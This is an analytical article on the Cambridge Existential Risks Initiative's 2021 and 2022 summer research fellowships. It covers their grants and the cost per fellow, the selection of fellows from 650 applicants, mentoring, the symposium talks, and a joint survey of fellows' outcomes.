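# The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative summer research fellowships of 2021 and 2022

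## How the fellowship began and who paid for it

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) began as a student's project at the University of Cambridge. In the summers of 2021 and 2022 it ran a research fellowship that paid students and people early in their careers to work on existential risks for eight to ten weeks. A separate organisation, ERA, has run the fellowship since 2023.

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse or loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are advanced AI, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Research on them has no single method. For example, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) put out work in the winter of 2021–22 on preparing for an asteroid strike and on the diplomacy of nuclear disarmament. Nandini Shiralkar, who founded CERI, argued in Trinity College's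 *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* that people who think about global risks rarely think about the extreme end, where all of humanity is at stake, and that even a small chance of that is serious enough that somebody should be working on it. People in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, add that the field is small, so one more capable researcher should contribute more to it than to a crowded one. Neither argument shows that a student lowers any risk in one summer, and funders who accept the case are mostly betting on what the student does afterwards.

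A mentored summer fellowship is cheap to run. The organisers choose promising applicants, pay them a stipend and pair each with a more experienced researcher to work on a question for the length of a university vacation. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and its Swiss counterpart, CHERI, ran summer programmes similar to CERI's. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that later paid for most of CERI's work, described SERI's programme as matching promising students with mentors in the field (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2022).

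### The first summer, 2021

Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded CERI in April 2021. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA's original name) wrote in December 2022 that CERI aimed to reduce existential risk by raising awareness of it and promoting research on it. The summer fellowship was CERI's flagship project.

CERI's first fellows had fewer alternatives than applicants in a normal year. The best-known programme of this kind in Britain, the fellowship run by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, did not open in 2021. That spring, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) told prospective applicants that junior researchers had few such openings for the summer. SERI opened its own ten-week internship, previously limited to Stanford students, to applicants worldwide, ran it online, and accepted an offer of help from FHI's staff. Anyone who could work remotely could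 therefore at least apply to SERI.

The money came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that build up the effective altruism community. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists a grant of $50,450 to EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, to pay ten fellows to take part in CERI's eight-week programme.

The fund's managers explained the grant by pointing to similar programmes that FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had run in earlier years, of which they had formed good impressions. They thought such summers could be a great way for people to catch up with EA thinking and test their fit for research. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because FHI was an established institute with senior researchers on its staff, whereas CERI was a few months old and had to find mentors elsewhere or do without. The managers also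 cited no figures from the earlier programmes.

The second aim, testing fit, is hard to evaluate because a fellow's questionnaire score may not show how much they learned about their aptitude. Fellows may score the summer highly because they enjoyed eight weeks among like-minded people, even if they learned little about whether research suits them. Those who learn that it does not suit them may score the summer poorly, although the test succeeded. An evaluator would have to ask fellows what they concluded about themselves and check later whether they acted on it.

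The grant may be only weak evidence of CERI's quality. The fund accepted 71% of the applications it considered in that round, excluding desk rejections and withdrawals. Its managers said the rate looked high at first, but after a quick review they concluded that their decisions had been broadly right. CERI's grant was one of only three, out of 42, that the report highlighted, so the managers evidently liked the project more than most.

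The fund's managers wrote up the grant after the summer had ended. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher and one of the managers, had evaluated the application. In a single sentence, the only published evaluation of the 2021 programme, he said he thought it had gone well, "based on survey data and my rough sense of the fellows".

Shlegeris's favourable impression of CERI carries some weight. He had seen survey responses, seems to have been somewhat acquainted with the fellows, and had no obvious reason to flatter a $50,000 grant. However, he was judging the result of his own recommendation. His wording is also less enthusiastic than in the same report's entry on the Student Career Team, another grantee, whose summer programme he thought had left "solid evidence" of a lot of value. Daniel and colleagues explained that they were keeping all their write-ups short to save time for grantmaking,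 so the brevity of the CERI entry is not a sign of doubt.

Outsiders can check almost none of this. The survey is unpublished, so nobody outside the fund and CERI knows what the questions were, how many of the ten fellows answered, or whether they answered before the summer, after it, or both. With so few fellows, two or three missing replies could change the results, especially if the least satisfied didn't reply. There is no known comparison group or follow-up of where the ten went next.

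No call for applications from 2021 appears to be public, nor does any record of the number of applicants, the stipend, the mentors or the projects, so it is unclear whether the fellows worked together in Cambridge or from home, as SERI's fellows did that year, and whether any worked on AI safety. The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists only one post from 2021 under the fellowship, which is the fund's report.

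The reported numbers of fellows roughly agree. Shiralkar, posting as nandini (2023), wrote in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* that there had been more than 60 fellows over the three summers to 2023. There were ten in 2021 and 24 in 2022, and Trinity College counted 31 in 2023, for a total of 65.

### Open Philanthropy's grant for 2022

For CERI's second summer, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $509,543 for a research programme in Cambridge for students working on topics related to existential risk reduction. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays out many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the grant to March 2022. It was ten times what the EA Infrastructure Fund had given the year before. The programme also grew from ten fellows to 24, and from eight weeks to ten.

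Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship after inviting applications for outreach work that would draw more people into efforts to make the long-term future go better. On that description, the fellows' papers were a means of producing people who stay in the field. The organisers likewise called the fellowship a research training programme in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022). Neither the quality nor the number of the papers is therefore enough to show whether the grant succeeded.

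The change of funder was also hard to reverse, because a programme that moved to Open Philanthropy could not count on returning to the smaller EA Infrastructure Fund if a renewal fell through. In late 2021 the fund tentatively decided not to support, by default, organisations that already had Open Philanthropy money and planned to apply there again. Its managers wanted to avoid duplicating work and topping up grants whose size Open Philanthropy had chosen deliberately. They allowed exceptions, for instance for urgent and unforeseen needs.

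Sources differ on the exact amount for 2022. The EA Forum's wiki page *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* puts Open Philanthropy's support for the fellowship at "nearly $750,000" as of July 2022, about $240,000 more than the March grant. According to the page's edit history, that figure came from Open Philanthropy's grants database.

The higher figure does not look like a typing error, because a later total also implies it. In December 2023 the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* page listed about $1,750,000 for the fellowship to date and named two grants in a footnote, the 2022 grant and one from 2023. Open Philanthropy had first published the 2023 grant as £815,760, or about $1,014,116. Subtracting that leaves roughly $736,000 for 2022, which again fits "nearly $750,000", and the footnote attributes all of it to a single grant.

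Open Philanthropy may have first published the 2022 grant at about $736,000 and lowered the figure afterwards, or there may have been a second grant in 2022 that is no longer publicly listed. Published figures for related grants have been lowered before. Open Philanthropy cut its figure for 2023 to £661,720 in April 2025, and the sum in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2023), a small award for student group expenses, went from $50,006 to about $31,263. Both of those entries include a note about the change, though, and the March 2022 entry has none. Open Philanthropy's later pages mention only its March 2022 support, which makes a second grant less likely. A downward revision therefore seems the likelier explanation, but no public source confirms it.

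### What a fellow cost

Grant funding per fellow differed greatly between the two summers, and the 2022 figure depends on which total is right.

| | 2021 | 2022, March grant | 2022, EA Forum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant money | $50,450 | $509,543 | about $736,000–750,000 |
| Fellows | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Length in weeks | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Per fellow | about $5,000 | about $21,000 | about $31,000 |
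| Per fellow per week | about $630 | about $2,100 | about $3,100 |

Funding per fellow rose fourfold in a year, probably because the two grants paid for different things. The fund described the 2021 money as paying the fellows to participate, which suggests it covered little besides stipends. If each fellow in 2022 received about $7,400, stipends came to some $178,000, or 35% of the March grant (24% of the higher total). That is $740 a week, against at most about $630 in 2021, so fellows' pay rose only modestly. Most of the increase was in the remaining $332,000 or so, nearly $14,000 a fellow, which had to cover free accommodation and anything else the organisers charged to the grant, such as their own salaries, office space and events. No published budget shows how they divided it.

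The 2021 fellowship presumably had costs of that kind too. The organisers may have worked unpaid, the fellows may have found their own rooms or stayed at home, or EA Cambridge may have paid for some of this from other funds. The $50,450 grant would not reflect any of this, so $5,000 is a better estimate of what a fellow's time costs than of what it costs to run a fellowship. A new programme that budgets from the 2021 figure will need either volunteers and free rooms or a second funder.

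SERI's grants allow a partial comparison. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) records a grant of $210,000 expressly for stipends, in the year SERI worked online. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 towards SERI's 2022 summer programme as a whole. It put more into CERI's second summer than into SERI's programme of the same year, at least through these grants. SERI's cost per fellow cannot be calculated from the grants without its head counts, and the grants do not show which programme was better value.

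All these figures are also estimates because a funder agrees to a grant in advance, based on a budget, and actual spending can be lower or higher. The organisers may return what is left, carry it into the next year or find more money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's later reductions, for which it gave no reason, show that a published award can differ from the final one by a fifth or more. Grant totals also leave out the time that mentors and students gave for free. Calculating the actual cost per fellow would require CERI's accounts for the two summers, which do not appear to be public. Without them, the best estimate of what Open Philanthropy paid per fellow in 2022 is about $21,000, or $31,000 if the Forum's editors had the final sum right.

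## Choosing fellows and running the 2022 programme

### Planning and the timetable

CERI's team grew from six to twelve people between its first and second summers, and the organisers ended up with what Shiralkar called "a completely different model" for the fellowship. Shiralkar did not explain publicly what was wrong with the old model, so a new organiser can copy the 2022 design but can't learn much from the one it replaced.

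The programme's goals changed less than its design. Shiralkar had written a strategy document in May 2021, partly to decide whether to run a fellowship that summer at all, and reported in April 2022 that it had not changed much since. The immediate measure of success was whether people turned their careers towards reducing existential risk, which Shiralkar thought a summer fellowship could achieve and the team could "somewhat measure". The document also listed ways CERI might fail, including being boring, being impenetrable, and not noticing that the work was producing little value. Shiralkar advised other founders to rate the severity of each possible failure, estimate its probability and plan how to avoid it.

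Organisers need to say beforehand how much value they expect from a programme if they are to notice that it is producing little. Shiralkar gave example targets for CERI's work with Cambridge students: 1,000 would hear of its activities, 100 would take its introductory course, and 25% would still be involved six months later. No comparable target for the fellowship appears to be public.

The organisers spent the autumn planning, when many students arrange their summer work. In the United States, finance, consulting and software firms receive most of their internship applications before December. Shiralkar said CERI had considered recruiting earlier for this reason, particularly because of finance internships. But the organisers needed the time to build the team, review the first summer, think through each cause area, compile lists of projects and write the application form. Open Philanthropy's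 grant dates only from March 2022, so money may also have been a constraint, although Shiralkar did not mention it.

CERI therefore recruited in the spring. According to dates on the EA Forum, it introduced its climate, AI, nuclear and miscellaneous tracks between 17 and 30 March, and applications closed on 3 April. CERI planned to notify successful applicants by mid or late April, which left about ten weeks to settle projects and mentors before the fellowship, which ran from 4 July to 9 September.

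CERI probably lost some of the less committed applicants because of its late start. A student who is set on working on existential risk can accept a bank's offer in November as a backup and withdraw in April. Someone newer to the field is less likely to do this, because withdrawing can damage a relationship with a professor or employer and a second round of applications is tiring. In a comment on *EA orgs should accept Summer 2023 interns by January*, a computer science student described feeling pressure to find an internship before the winter break, while most AI safety programmes did not open until spring. The student was tempted to settle for an ordinary internship.

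One student's comment can't show how many people CERI lost this way, and CERI had plenty of applicants. The timing may also have mattered less to students looking for think-tank work, since some of those positions open in February or March. Still, a spring deadline tends to exclude undecided people, whose careers a fellowship is most likely to change.

### Choosing 24 fellows from 650 applicants

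CERI advertised on the EA Forum, in effective altruism chat groups, and on LinkedIn and Facebook, where it spent about £500. About 650 people applied for 24 places, so it accepted 3.7%. SERI accepted about 10% of its roughly 325 applicants that year, and CHERI about a quarter of its 80.

Anyone could apply. CERI's call for applications, which Shiralkar wrote, said the organisers would assess people on their ability to contribute to existential risk research and their motivation to reduce the risks. The first stage was a form with essay questions that took about two hours. Two people marked each form blind. One was the cause area lead, the organiser responsible for selection and mentor matching in the applicant's field of risk. Applicants who passed had a short interview.

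This is a sensible way to choose among people who have few achievements yet. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, according to *Announcing ERA* (nandini, 2022), the post in which Shiralkar launched the fellowship's successor. Few undergraduates have publications, and an essay at least shows how they reason. If blind marking hid names and universities, as the term usually implies, it also made markers less likely to mistake a famous university for ability.

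The process took a lot of time, though. At two hours each, 650 applicants spent 1,300 hours on the form, and people CERI turned down spent all but about 50 of those hours. The 24 fellows did perhaps 9,600 hours of research over the summer, roughly seven for every hour applicants spent on the form. The organisers had 1,300 readings to do, which at ten minutes each, only a guess, is more than five weeks of full-time work for one person.

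Readers of Shiralkar's post argued about this in the comments. One reader, Rina, remembered the applications taking a long time and proposed a first filter with shorter questions. Rina supposed that a fifth of the 650 applicants were weak candidates who would get no feedback. Replacing an hour-long application with a 20-minute form would save those 130 people 87 hours in total, or about 217 hours if the application took two hours, as CERI estimated. Rina also knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications to similar fellowships and were frustrated not to learn how they had done. Rina thought applicants who narrowly missed a place lost the most from getting no feedback.

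Moritz von Knebel, a 2022 fellow, defended the long application form. Writing a proposal had forced von Knebel to turn a vague idea into a project and to read research agendas to check that it filled a gap. Von Knebel thought this would have been time well spent even after a rejection, but admitted to a possible bias. Von Knebel also doubted that the lost hours were worth much, since most applicants were students, and estimated that individual feedback would take a few hundred hours. Shiralkar added that CERI had weighed short forms against long ones and wanted one that would help applicants explore the field. Several applicants had said they learned something from it.

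The evidence that applicants benefited is weak. In the spring Shiralkar had counted at least five who called the form inspiring or educational, out of a pool that reached 650, and people waiting for a decision have a reason to be polite. Von Knebel got in, and nobody seems to have asked the 626 applicants who didn't. The benefit is plausible for applicants who already had a rough idea to develop, but under Rina's proposal they could still write the essay after passing a short first stage. A programme that expects several hundred applications should probably use two written stages, though a single long form would do little harm with 80 applicants.

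CERI's form was not unusual for its length. SERI (2022) expected most people to need between one and four hours for its own application.

Choosing partly on motivation also affects what a programme can later claim to have achieved, because committed applicants are safer choices but are also more likely to have entered the field without CERI. Shiralkar acknowledged that, with so many applicants, CERI might have filtered for earlier involvement in existential risk more heavily than a similar programme in Chicago, where about two-thirds of the fellows were new to the subject. CHERI deliberately took some applicants who knew less about it because it thought that they were riskier choices but that the programme might change their lives more.

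### Support and mentoring

For the ten weeks, fellows received £5,600, a room at Emmanuel College, food, travel and a desk in a shared office in central Cambridge. CERI also arranged discussions with researchers and trips to Oxford and London. With accommodation paid for, a student without savings could afford to come, and fellows met constantly because they shared a college and an office. But this arrangement meant that nobody could take part while keeping a job or family commitments elsewhere.

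Each fellow was to have weekly mentoring from a researcher in a related field. Cause area leads arranged the matches before the summer started, based on the project a fellow wanted to pursue and the kind of mentoring they thought would help most in the long run. CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* offered mentors £40 an hour and promised to send them a list of fellows with similar interests. Some mentors may have declined the money or worked unpaid hours. One paid hour a week comes to £400 a fellow over the summer, about 7% of the stipend. CERI probably found it harder to find the right mentors and persuade them to take on a student than to pay them.

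For most tracks, the leads had recruited a pool of mentors before applications closed. They could not do this for the miscellaneous and meta track, which took projects outside AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change. In *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview*, Aldred (2022) therefore asked applicants to that track to name one or more possible mentors. This let CERI accept topics its organisers knew little about, such as space governance, but it favoured people who already knew researchers or were confident enough to write to strangers. Aldred published the post on 30 March, so anyone who first learned of the requirement there had less than five days to think of a name.

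### Careers before papers

CERI's theory of change, its explicit account of how the programme's activities were meant to lead to its goal, had two paths. Aldred's *Nuclear Risk Overview* sets them out for the nuclear track. The smaller, more direct path was for a fellow's research to influence grantmakers and people choosing careers, and perhaps policymakers through them. The larger was for fellows to gain skills and meet senior researchers, so that the field would later have more people able to do good work. In CERI's *Climate Change Overview*, the organisers likewise aimed to help fellows continue in the subject after the summer. ERA's 2023 theory of change also rests mainly on fellows' later careers.

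In the call for applications, however, Shiralkar described successful projects as ones that would slightly reduce the likelihood of catastrophe, and called learning, skills and testing one's fit for research "a secondary goal". Shiralkar may have meant this as advice on choosing a project, having also written there that CERI hoped to reduce the risks by increasing the number of people able to work on them. After the summer, Aldred said the theory of change was more about training fellows for "counterfactually more impactful careers" than about the direct effect of what they produced. "Counterfactually" here means compared with what a fellow would have done without the programme.

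A programme that puts papers first should choose the people who already write the best ones, give them questions that somebody needs answered, and discourage changes of direction. One that puts fellows' careers first can accept a weak paper from someone who learned a lot, and should give considerable weight to what that person would otherwise have done.

Aldred took the career argument further than the other organisers and suggested that some people who wanted to work on AI governance should spend the summer on nuclear risk. Aldred argued that AI governance was hard to enter and so undeveloped that a beginner could do little of direct use. Only about 12 full-time equivalents in the existential risk community worked on nuclear risk, two-thirds of them at one organisation, so a junior researcher could still answer useful questions. The fellow would also learn about geopolitics and policy, find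 out whether research suited them, and have something to show a later employer.

Aldred admitted that the knowledge and contacts would fit AI governance imperfectly, and proposed to fill part of the gap by letting nuclear fellows join a seminar course on governing AI. Other fields, such as cybersecurity or policy on emerging technologies, might also be better training. Aldred mostly compared a nuclear project with an ordinary internship plus some evening reading about AI, which seemed by far the most likely alternative for someone who could not get a summer place in AI governance. But CERI was itself offering AI governance places, so for an applicant it would have accepted on either track, the relevant alternative was a mentored AI project in the same office. The case for nuclear work is much weaker against that alternative, and depends on Aldred's more tentative suggestion that nuclear questions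 are a better test of fit because their results are easier to use.

### The AI safety track and the symposium

CERI divided its AI safety track into alignment and governance. Alignment covered how an AI system might come to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how to control it if it did. Governance covered the conditions under which people develop advanced AI, its misuse, and its interaction with other dangerous technologies. The organisers presented the track mainly as a way for people to find out whether such research suited them. They offered mentors from the field, the company of around ten other AI fellows, and the option of taking EA Cambridge's seminar courses on AI safety.

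The fellows presented their work at a symposium on 5 September. Aldred's full list has 19 talks by 21 fellows: six on AI, four on biological risk, four on nuclear risk, two on extreme climate change and three on miscellaneous topics. The AI talks are split evenly between the strands.

| Strand | Fellow | Subject | Mentors | Recording online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Alexander Davies | Surprising ways in which neural networks generalise | Lauro Langosco | Yes |
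| Technical | Pranav Gade | Infrastructure for advanced machine learning systems | Jeffrey Ladish | No |
| Technical | Tim Farrelly | An "empathy mechanism" for AI agents | Ivana Dusparic, Tim Franzmeyer, Christian Schroeder de Witt | Yes |
| Governance | Somsubhro Bagchi | How developers and deployers of large models should share duties under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Risto Uuk | No |
| Governance | Catherine Brewer | AI in government surveillance | Cecil Abungu | Yes |
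| Governance | Yilin Huang | Industry-led safety practices and their lessons for governing advanced AI | Claire Boine | Yes |

Three fellows have no talk on the list. Even if all three were in the AI track, it had only nine fellows, slightly fewer than CERI expected. AI also came up in other tracks. Jim Buhler, in the miscellaneous track, studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems. Peter Rautenbach, in the nuclear track, examined what could go wrong if states use machine learning in nuclear command, which is close to the combination of subjects Aldred had recommended.

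CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) gives more detail on two of these projects. Brewer used earlier technologies and past changes in state surveillance to predict how AI would affect surveillance over the next 15 years, then asked how far technical measures could protect privacy without losing the benefits. Rautenbach focused on early-warning systems, where a false alarm could influence a decision in a crisis, and recommended more research funding and better training for operators. Both subjects are large for a ten-week project, though a defence ministry could act on Rautenbach's proposals.

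Five of the 19 talks, including Gade's and Bagchi's, were not available to watch. Aldred attributed this to "infohazards or other reasons" without giving the reason for each talk. An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. A talk on complying with a European regulation seems an unlikely example, so some of the five were probably withheld for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished work or a speaker's preference. Withholding a dangerous result is clearly right, but it leaves the fellow with less to show an employer and outsiders with less evidence for judging the programme. An organiser can help outsiders by stating why each talk was withheld, or at least how many were hazardous.

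### What supervisors kept telling fellows

Aldred co-led CERI that summer and led the nuclear track at SERI. Aldred gave similar comments to one fellow after another, and wrote them up from memory in August 2022. The comments came from both programmes and Aldred did not count them, so they show which mistakes recurred but not how common each was at CERI.

Many fellows seem to have started without a clear idea of who would use their work. One proposed a project to reduce hostility between two parties, whose names Aldred removed. Aldred asked what would have to happen just before relations improved, who would have to do it, and how the research would reach those people. The fellow's answer was advocacy, and Aldred then asked what that would cost. Aldred advised another fellow, who was writing for a particular grantmaker, to contact the grantmaker early and ask which conclusions would help with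 a decision. This was realistic for CERI because most of its projects were supposed to end in an EA Forum post or a document for a decision-maker in effective altruism.

Fellows also read for too long before they wrote. One had spent a lot of time searching the literature for a definition that was not central to the paper, and Aldred would have preferred the fellow to make up a workable one and move on. Aldred argued that people who begin writing early discover what they still need to read. Starting too early is also a mistake, but Aldred thought it rarer and less harmful. Related advice was to keep the scope narrow and leave the remaining questions to later work.

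When fellows did write, they often held back their conclusions. Aldred told them to state an overall view near the top and to replace words like "possibly" with figures such as "30% likely". Aldred reasoned that after a summer on a narrow topic, a fellow knows more about it than almost any reader, so sharing the fellow's view should on average make readers' beliefs more accurate. That is true only if the fellow has looked at the evidence fairly and readers do not mistake the number for a measurement. Aldred also suggested spending five minutes listing counterarguments before answering any of them, which helps fellows look at the evidence fairly.

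Some of the advice suits effective altruist readers better than others. Aldred discouraged academic prose and thought links could replace a bibliography, which works for a Forum post but not for a journal submission. Fellows who were also writing academic papers had to learn both styles. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, for example, worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA and were preparing an academic review paper as well as a policy briefing, according to CSER.

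One reader of Aldred's advice worried that beginners who try hard to have a direct impact choose huge, badly defined problems, get stuck and produce nothing. The reader suggested that they write early, but on easier and less important questions. Aldred partly agreed, and had already told fellows that training could be a project's main purpose and that this was probably best at their stage. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a fellow can practise writing for a specific reader on a modest question.

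Other junior researchers make these mistakes too. *Frank Feedback Given To Very Junior Researchers* opens with the complaint that beginners are too ambitious and miss considerations that could overturn their conclusions. In *Advice to junior AI governance researchers*, a supervisor on ERA's later AI fellowship listed the lack of a clear audience among the most common reasons why research fails to add value. Organisers can therefore expect these problems and plan for them. Aldred's advice appeared on 15 August, at the start of the seventh of CERI's ten weeks. Fellows had already heard much of it in person, but questions about audience and scope are easiest to settle before a project begins. CERI had about ten weeks to ask them between making its offers and the first day of the programme.

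## What the 2022 survey of fellows found

The fellows' own view of the summer comes from a joint survey, known as JERIS, of everyone at CERI, SERI and CHERI. The idea came up in a conversation between L Rudolf L, who was involved with CERI, and CHERI's founder, Naomi Nederlof. Rudolf analysed the answers and published them in September 2022. Each programme also ran its own feedback survey and impact assessment. Aldred, a supervisor, told prospective applicants that September that CERI was still evaluating its impact, and no full results appear to be public.

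Rudolf had a stake in the outcome because they had worked with CERI since September 2021 and helped design the fellowship's application process. Rudolf disclosed this and added that others had run the fellowship day to day. People from all three programmes chose the questions, but Rudolf alone sorted the free-text answers into categories. Deliberate bias seems unlikely, since the write-up includes several results unfavourable to CERI.

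### How the survey lost most of its comparisons

The organisers surveyed the fellows at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of about 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one survey and 50 answered the last. Rudolf could match the first and last answers of only 25 fellows.

Much of this loss came from the way the survey protected fellows' identities. A fellow's programme, cause area and gender were often enough to identify them, especially if they were a woman or worked in one of the smaller fields. The organisers worried that fellows would hold back criticism, so they asked each to make up a code from personal details, or pick a random number, and enter it every time. They asked about programme, cause area and gender only in the last questionnaire. If a fellow skipped it, or entered a different code, Rudolf could not tell which programme their earlier answers belonged to. Twice, two fellows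 came up with the same code, so Rudolf had to discard four sets of answers.

Rudolf matched 29 of the 50 final answers to the middle questionnaire and 25 to the first, and 20 people completed all three. The other 16 final answers matched neither. Some of those fellows had presumably skipped the earlier rounds, and others may have forgotten how they made their code. If Rudolf counted people by their codes, anyone who used two codes counts twice, and the true number of respondents is a little below 68. It would have been safer for somebody outside the programmes to send each fellow a personal link and keep the list of names.

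The results on how individuals changed therefore cover about a third of the fellows, or roughly eight people per programme. The fellows who filled in forms at the end of the summer may also have been happier or more diligent than the rest. Figures for CERI alone are based on at most 24 people.

### What fellows would have done instead

At the start, the organisers asked fellows what they would have done if the programme had rejected them. Across the three programmes, the most common answers were an internship unrelated to effective altruism or existential risk, independent research or study, nothing related to a career, and a job in effective altruism outside existential risk. If a fellow named several alternatives, their one vote was split evenly among them.

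So most fellows were not giving up a place on a similar mentored programme, although a few would have gone to one of the other initiatives. Several of those who planned to do independent research mentioned grants from FTX's regranting scheme, which let selected individuals give out the cryptocurrency exchange's charitable money. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and later fellows did not have this alternative.

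The answers cover only one summer, though, and CERI wanted to change fellows' careers. A student who would have spent July at a software firm might still have applied for a job in AI safety the next year. Also, if CERI had turned a fellow down, it would have given the place to the next person on a list of 650, so it gained only the difference between the two by picking that fellow.

Fellows' career plans at the start of the fellowship leaned towards research. Many intended to do a PhD, and technical AI alignment and building the effective altruism or existential risk community were also popular. The organisers did not ask about career plans again at the end, which Rudolf regretted, so the survey does not show whether the plans changed.

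### Why fellows' commitment did not rise

At the start and end of the programme, the organisers asked fellows to estimate the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 0.8 at the start and no higher at the end. CERI's fellows were about as committed as SERI's, while CHERI's were less committed by about one standard deviation.

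This result is awkward for CERI, which measured its immediate success by whether people turned their careers towards existential risk. Rudolf suggested that the probability may have had little room to rise because it started at 0.8. But a rise to 0.9 would have halved the average fellow's estimated chance of ending up elsewhere.

CHERI's fellows had more room to raise their estimates, and their answers changed more. The largest increase in the survey came from a CHERI fellow, but four others at CHERI ended the summer with much lower estimates than they began with. A ceiling effect can't explain those decreases, which may even be a good result if those fellows learned that the work did not suit them.

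Nederlof's reply to the results suggests selection as an explanation, since CHERI had deliberately admitted some newcomers to existential risk. Nederlof wrote that most of the applicants unfamiliar with the subject had come through CHERI's advertisements in Swiss university newsletters. CERI and SERI advertised largely to people already interested in effective altruism.

The organiser of the Chicago School of Existential Risk, a full-time, in-person, 12-week fellowship at the University of Chicago, reported a larger change. Most of its fellows that summer were new to the subject. By the end, these newcomers thought existential risk was much more important than they had before and said they knew far more about it. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics, which they had not written at the start.

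Chicago's results fit the selection explanation, but they are not directly comparable. Its organiser gave no figures and had used a different questionnaire after learning of the joint survey too late to join it. Almost anyone would feel more familiar with a subject after 12 weeks of studying it, and intending to work on related topics is a much weaker commitment than expecting to spend five years on them. Shiralkar replied that the events a programme held and the projects its fellows chose could also affect the answers, and proposed that the two programmes coordinate their surveys in future.

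Selection and the ceiling are probably parts of one explanation, because CERI chose fellows partly for their motivation and so selected people who were already close to the ceiling.

The question may also have been unable to detect the effect it was meant to measure, a possibility that neither Rudolf nor the commenters raised. Fellows gave their first estimate after the programme had accepted them. Suppose a fellow thinks the chance of such a career is 0.6 without the fellowship and 0.8 with it. That fellow should answer 0.8 on the first day and, if the summer goes as expected, 0.8 on the last. The fellowship would have added 0.2, but the survey would show no change. The flat average is therefore weak evidence that the programmes had no effect on careers, and no evidence that they had one.

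### Did fellows get better at research?

The results on research skill seem to conflict. Networking, learning to do research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs came top when fellows chose the most valuable parts of their programme from a list. But when they rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be doing a research project of a year or more, the average hardly changed over the summer, because many ratings rose slightly and a few fell a lot.

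Fellows also rated their gain in research skill on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. The average was 5.7, which Rudolf read as slightly better than an internship. But the midpoint of the scale is 5.5, so fellows who were unsure and chose a number near the middle would have produced almost the same average. Some fellows had probably never done an academic internship and had to imagine one.

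One reader asked in the comments how fellows could learn research skills without becoming more comfortable doing research, and wondered whether most had been comfortable to begin with. Rudolf thought this possible and offered two more explanations. Fellows may have become more skilled but also discovered how hard research is, so their confidence stayed the same. Or they may not have improved much, and said they had because they wanted to believe it.

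The large falls in comfort are consistent with some fellows discovering how hard research is. Wishful thinking fits the results less well, since fellows who wanted to believe they had learned a lot would probably have rated their gain well above 5.7. Fellows were willing to give high scores, rating their enjoyment at 8 or 9 out of 10.

As a check, the organisers also asked how comfortable fellows would be starting an organisation or running a major event. At all three programmes, comfort with such projects rose more than comfort with research, although none of the programmes taught fellows how to run them. Rudolf concluded that the programmes raised fellows' confidence in research no more than their confidence in anything else, perhaps because young people grow more confident with experience. The check is imperfect because fellows began less comfortable with these projects than with research,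 so they had more room to improve.

The way the organisers asked the questions may also explain part of the conflict. Fellows picked the most valuable parts of the programme without saying how valuable each was, so learning research could rank near the top even if everyone learned only a little. The two results may also partly describe different people, because all 50 people who answered the last questionnaire could pick from that list, whereas Rudolf could track changes in comfort for only 25.

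The survey does not show whether CERI's fellows became better researchers. Rudolf and the reader agreed that someone other than the fellows would have to judge that.

### Where CERI differed from the other programmes

Most of the results above pool the three programmes. On some questions Rudolf described CERI's fellows separately.

| | All three programmes | CERI |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, out of 10 | 8 to 9 | About one point higher than the other two |
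| Usefulness of mentor, out of 10 | Generally useful, but in two clusters | Many top scores, as at SERI |
| Source of the project idea | Varied widely | Mostly the fellow; at SERI, mostly other people |
| Women among respondents | 14–30%, depending on the programme | Apparently the highest share |
| Hours lost to organisational problems | A few extreme answers | One fellow reported 200 |

The wording of the scale may partly explain why mentor ratings fell into two clusters. The organisers labelled the lowest score, 1, "not very useful", so a fellow with a merely disappointing mentor could reasonably have chosen it. Rudolf called the label a mistake. Almost everyone found their mentor pleasant to deal with.

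The difference in project ideas probably comes from the applications. SERI did not ask for a project proposal, while CERI's leads matched mentors to the project a fellow already wanted to do. Fellows who start with their own idea get practice in choosing a question, which they will need as researchers. But they are also more likely to work on a question nobody is waiting to have answered, a problem Aldred repeatedly encountered. The figures come from the middle questionnaire, for which Rudolf could identify the programme of only 29 people, so "most CERI fellows" may mean seven or eight.

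Women were especially scarce in technical AI safety. Women in the survey enjoyed the programmes as much as men did, felt as much a part of them, and could ask as many fellows for career help. There were so few women that the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The 200 hours that one CERI fellow reported losing amount to half of a ten-week summer at 40 hours a week. Three CHERI fellows put their losses at between 30 and 100 hours. Rudolf suspected that some people had misread the question and counted all the time they could have saved in perfect circumstances. But the CERI fellow also rated their gain in research skill at 1 out of 10, which suggests that something did go wrong. They still rated their enjoyment of the summer at 7 out of 10, so an organiser who looked only at enjoyment would have missed the problem.

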